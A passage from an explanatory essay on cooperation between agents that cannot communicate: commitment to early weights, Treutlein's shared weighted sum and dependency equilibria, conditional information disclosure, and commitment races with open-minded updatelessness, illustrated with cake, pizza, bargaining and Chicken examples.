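| **Weights set on day one** | 0 | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| **Weights set on day two** | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| **No compromise** | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |

Using the knowledge leaves each agent 0.4 worse off on average. Without the 20% bonus for sending cake to the other agent, it would eliminate the entire gain from compromise. The day-one weights would still give both units to whoever liked the flavor more, for an average of 2 each. But once the agents knew the flavor, any extra cake for one would come out of the other's share. No trade could benefit both, so each would average 1.5, the same as without a compromise.

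Both agents learned which flavor the machine made. Copies with identical payoffs can update on a shared observation without loss, but these two can't, because the flavor makes one of them lucky and the other unlucky. When the machine makes strawberry, agent 2 is unlucky, and agent 1 benefits from what agent 2 does. Agent 2's choice is linked to what agent 1 does when the machine makes vanilla and agent 1 is unlucky. Agent 1's payoff under strawberry therefore depends on its policy for vanilla, so its payoffs aren't local.

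Oesterheld concludes that the agents should commit to the day-one weights. He also thinks equal weights have some appeal because someone who didn't yet know her place in the universe might choose them. He doubts that new information would shift the weights much in practice, since that would require reliable knowledge about distant civilizations.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's blog post *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* is more skeptical. It describes two brothers sharing a pizza when one is much hungrier. If they had agreed on a rule before either knew who would be hungrier, they might have given the hungrier one more. However, the post expresses doubt that agents with different values ever have such a neutral starting point, because most people have a rough idea of whether their own values will come out ahead. If someone commits to the early weights because she expects to win, she can't infer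 that people who expect to lose will commit too. This objection is serious because it casts doubt on the link between the agents' choices, and the day-one plan is better ex ante only if both agents follow it.

### Types and a shared weighted sum

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) formalizes the proposal as a *Bayesian game*, in which players have private information. Each player has a *type*, which describes its values and situation. The players share a prior over types, and each updates this prior on its own type, so a player of type *t* assigns probability p(*t*′|*t*) to any other player having type *t*′.

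Treutlein assumes that the benefits from different players simply add up. This excludes some values, such as caring about average well-being across the universe. If a player of type *t*′ provides u(*t*′→*t*) to a player of type *t*, then with *n* players the expected utility of type *t* is

EU(*t*) = u(*t*→*t*) + (*n* − 1) × Σ p(*t*′|*t*) u(*t*′→*t*), summed over every type *t*′.

When *n* is very large, the first term (what the player does for itself) hardly matters. A compromise then benefits type *t* if the expected help from other types exceeds what *t* loses when other players of its type spend less on their shared values. A player who is certain that everyone shares its type expects no help from other types, so it cannot expect to gain from a compromise.

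Oesterheld suspected that biased weights always waste something, but had no formal proof. Treutlein shows that all cooperators must maximize the same weighted sum to reach a *Pareto-optimal* outcome, in which no player can do better without another doing worse.

One of his examples shows why. Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. Alice's utility is the total number of units the two of them spend on her. Bob's utility is √(2*a*) + √(2*b*), where Alice spends *a* units on him and he spends *b* on himself. Three ways of choosing give these results:

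| | Alice spends on Bob | Bob spends on himself | Alice's utility | Bob's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No compromise** | 0 | 5 | 10 | 3.16 |
| **Alice gives Bob's utility a weight of 1, Bob gives it 3** | 0.5 | 4.5 | 10 | 4 |
| **Both give Bob's utility a weight of 2** | 2 | 2 | 11 | 4 |

In the middle row, Bob would gain 1 per unit if Alice spent slightly more on him, but he gains only a third as much from his own last bit of spending. Both can gain if each spends slightly more on the other. These rates match only when Alice and Bob use the same weights, and then no further trade would benefit both.

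The theorem doesn't determine which weights to share. Treutlein suggests the *Nash bargaining solution*, which maximizes the product of the players' gains over the outcome without a compromise. Here it gives Alice about 11.3 and Bob about 3.8. He prefers it to standard ways of rescaling utilities, which can leave someone worse off than with no compromise. But agents that never communicate have no obvious fallback outcome to measure their gains against. With more than two players, a subgroup may also do better by leaving the compromise.

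### Dependency equilibria

In a Nash equilibrium, each player's choice is best when the others' choices are held fixed. In Treutlein's model, this means everyone pursues only their own values. He therefore adapts the *dependency equilibrium*, which the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn presented in 2007. It is a joint probability distribution over all the players' actions, so their actions can depend on each other. Every action a player might take must have the highest expected utility for that player, conditional on taking it.

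Suppose the players in the copies' game either both cooperate, with probability 1 − ε, or both defect, with probability ε. A player expects 2 conditional on cooperating and 1 conditional on defecting. Cooperating remains better as ε shrinks to zero, so mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium. The limit is necessary because one can't condition on an action with probability zero. Mutual defection is also a dependency equilibrium, since defecting is always worth 1 more than cooperating when the choices are independent.

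Treutlein proves that any outcome that improves on an ordinary equilibrium for some players and harms none is a dependency equilibrium. These outcomes include the Nash bargaining solution and many less even divisions. A compromise can therefore fit the players' beliefs about each other, but the result doesn't give them a reason to hold those beliefs. Treutlein also acknowledges that an agent can't finish forming its beliefs before it starts to choose, because to work out what its choice implies about another agent, it must consider how the other is reasoning about it.

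### When the other type seems rare

The less likely a player thinks it is that others have a different type, the less it gains from trade. Suppose there are two types in symmetrical positions, and *q* is each player's probability that any other player has the other type. Each player can divide its resources between the two types' values. The calculations below compare two kinds of diminishing returns. In one, each player has one unit, and utility is the square root of what a type receives from that player. In the other, each player has 998 units, and utility is the natural logarithm of one plus what a type receives. The best common policy is:

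| *q* | Share given, square root | Gain over no trade | Share given, logarithm | Gain over no trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1/2** | 50% | 41% | 50% | 80% |
| **1/4** | 10% | 5% | 25% | 22% |
| **1/10** | 1.2% | 0.6% | 10% | 6% |

With square roots, a lower *q* reduces both the chance of meeting a player who will help and the amount each player gives. Stuart Armstrong called this a "double decrease", and it makes the gain fall roughly with the square of *q*. With logarithms, the first few units given are worth so much that players keep giving a share close to *q*, and the gain falls more slowly.

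Updating on one's own type is harmless in this example. Both types do the same calculation and expect the same gain, so a policy that is best for a player who knows its type is also best ex ante. Updating on the machine's flavor was different because the flavor distinguished a winner from a loser. Treutlein largely sets such cases aside by assuming that agents can commit to the compromise and won't change it when they learn more about their situation.

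### Disclosing on conditions

Agents that can communicate can also reveal what they know. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, study agents whose commitments can depend on each other's commitments. Earlier work had shown that programs able to read each other's code could cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, but it mostly assumed that they had no private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton let programs disclose private information conditionally. For example, a program can commit to reveal what it knows only to a program that commits to do the same.

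A simple bargaining problem shows why the conditions matter. A and B must divide 10 units. If they fight, they destroy 4 units and the winner takes the other 6. A is equally likely to be strong or weak, and would win a fight only if strong. Only A knows which it is, and B proposes the division. A strong A rejects any offer below 6, while a weak A accepts even 0. B can offer 6 and keep 4 for certain, or offer 0 and get 5 on average. B therefore offers 0, and they fight whenever A is strong.

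A could avoid the fight by proving its strength. But suppose that the proof would also reveal how to defeat it. A then has good reason to keep quiet unless it can rely on how B will respond. With conditional disclosure, A can commit to show its defenses only if B has committed to give a strong A 7 units. The payoffs become:

| | A's payoff, no disclosure | B's payoff, no disclosure | A's payoff, conditional disclosure | B's payoff, conditional disclosure |
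|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A is strong** | 6 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| **A is weak** | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

B's average rises from 5 to 6.5, a strong A gains 1, and a weak A loses nothing. Both agents can update on everything they know and still want the agreement.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that, under certain conditions, such commitments can support outcomes that are efficient even after all the private information is known. They also show how to write programs that achieve this approximately, so that no player can gain more than a small amount by switching to another program.

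Disclosure thus removes the need to exclude private information if every agent still prefers the agreement after learning the facts. Agents with identical goals meet this condition easily, because disclosure turns a private observation into a shared one. But disclosure doesn't help with the plan for the cake. On day two both agents already know the flavor and each other's tastes, and the unlucky agent wants to leave because of that knowledge. Disclosure also requires a channel between the agents and a way to check what they reveal, both of which Oesterheld's distant civilizations lack.

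### Racing to commit

An agent can also gain by ignoring what the other agent has done. *Open-minded updatelessness*, by Macé, Clifton and Kollin, illustrates this with Chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and each can dare (drive straight) or swerve. Alice gets 0 if she dares and the other driver swerves, −1 if only she swerves, and −10 if they crash. The other driver moves first but can perfectly predict Alice's policy.

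If Alice updates on seeing the predictor dare, she swerves, because −1 is better than −10. The predictor foresees this and dares. If her policy is to dare no matter what she sees, the predictor swerves and she gets 0. Macé and colleagues quote Daniel Kokotajlo's observation that in Chicken "the first one to throw out their steering wheel wins". He calls the general problem a *commitment race*. Each driver has a reason to commit to daring before learning whether the other has. If both do, they crash. Even a driver who recognizes this danger may commit too early, because taking time to think gives the other a chance to commit first.

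Whether Alice should always dare depends on her prior. Suppose that with probability *p* the other driver is "crazy" and dares whatever her policy is, as a driver who had already committed would. Always daring is then worth −10*p* to Alice, while swerving whenever the other driver dares is worth −1, so she should always dare only if *p* is below 1/10.

Now suppose that Alice commits to daring, and thinks of the possibility of a crazy driver only after she sees the other driver dare. Her prior gave this possibility no probability, so she can't use Bayes' rule to take it into account. A *closed-minded* updateless agent still keeps to its plan. In 2023 Macé and colleagues proposed *open-minded updatelessness*. When an open-minded agent thinks of a new possibility, it revises its prior to the one it now believes it should have started with, and then follows whichever policy still available to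 it is best under that prior.

If Alice decides that she should have given the crazy driver a probability of 50%, always daring is worth −5, so she swerves. If she decides it should have been 5%, always daring is worth −0.5, so she drives on. An ordinary updater would swerve in both cases, because a predictor who foresaw Alice's daring would have swerved, and this driver didn't, so it must be the crazy one. An open-minded agent can therefore still choose a crash it foresees, but not just because it failed to consider a possibility earlier.

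Macé and colleagues themselves raise the main objection, which is that an opponent can exploit Alice's willingness to revise her policy. If she would settle on 1/2, a normal predictor can dare on purpose, knowing that this will make her think of crazy drivers and swerve. She then gets −1 from an opponent who would have swerved for a closed-minded driver. Macé and colleagues consider a version that does not revise its policy when revising would make it exploitable. But that version has Alice choose a policy worth −5 under her new prior when another is worth −1. They show that no version can always both avoid exploitation and follow the best policy under its revised prior, and they prefer to accept some exploitation.

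Their proposal doesn't specify how Alice should decide what her earlier prior ought to have been, although her choice depends on whether she settles on more or less than 1/10. It also doesn't remove Soto's trade-off, because somebody must still decide which discoveries may change a policy. And an open-minded agent may want to make itself closed-minded, for instance because others can predict a fixed policy more easily. Doing so would restart the race, and Macé and colleagues leave open when an agent would do it. Abram Demski defended the open-minded approach in 2024. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a reference page that he edited in 2026, says the approach aims to allow some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence, because ordinary updateless theories in some senses don't learn.

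*Boomerang* instead proposes changing the rules of the race with a protocol that makes commitments binding only after a mandatory delay. When the delay ends, each participant confirms or withdraws its commitment, and can base that decision on what others decided earlier. Two drivers who had both announced that they would dare could then discover the conflict while they could still withdraw. But they would have to adopt the protocol before either made a binding commitment, and each would still prefer that the other withdraw.
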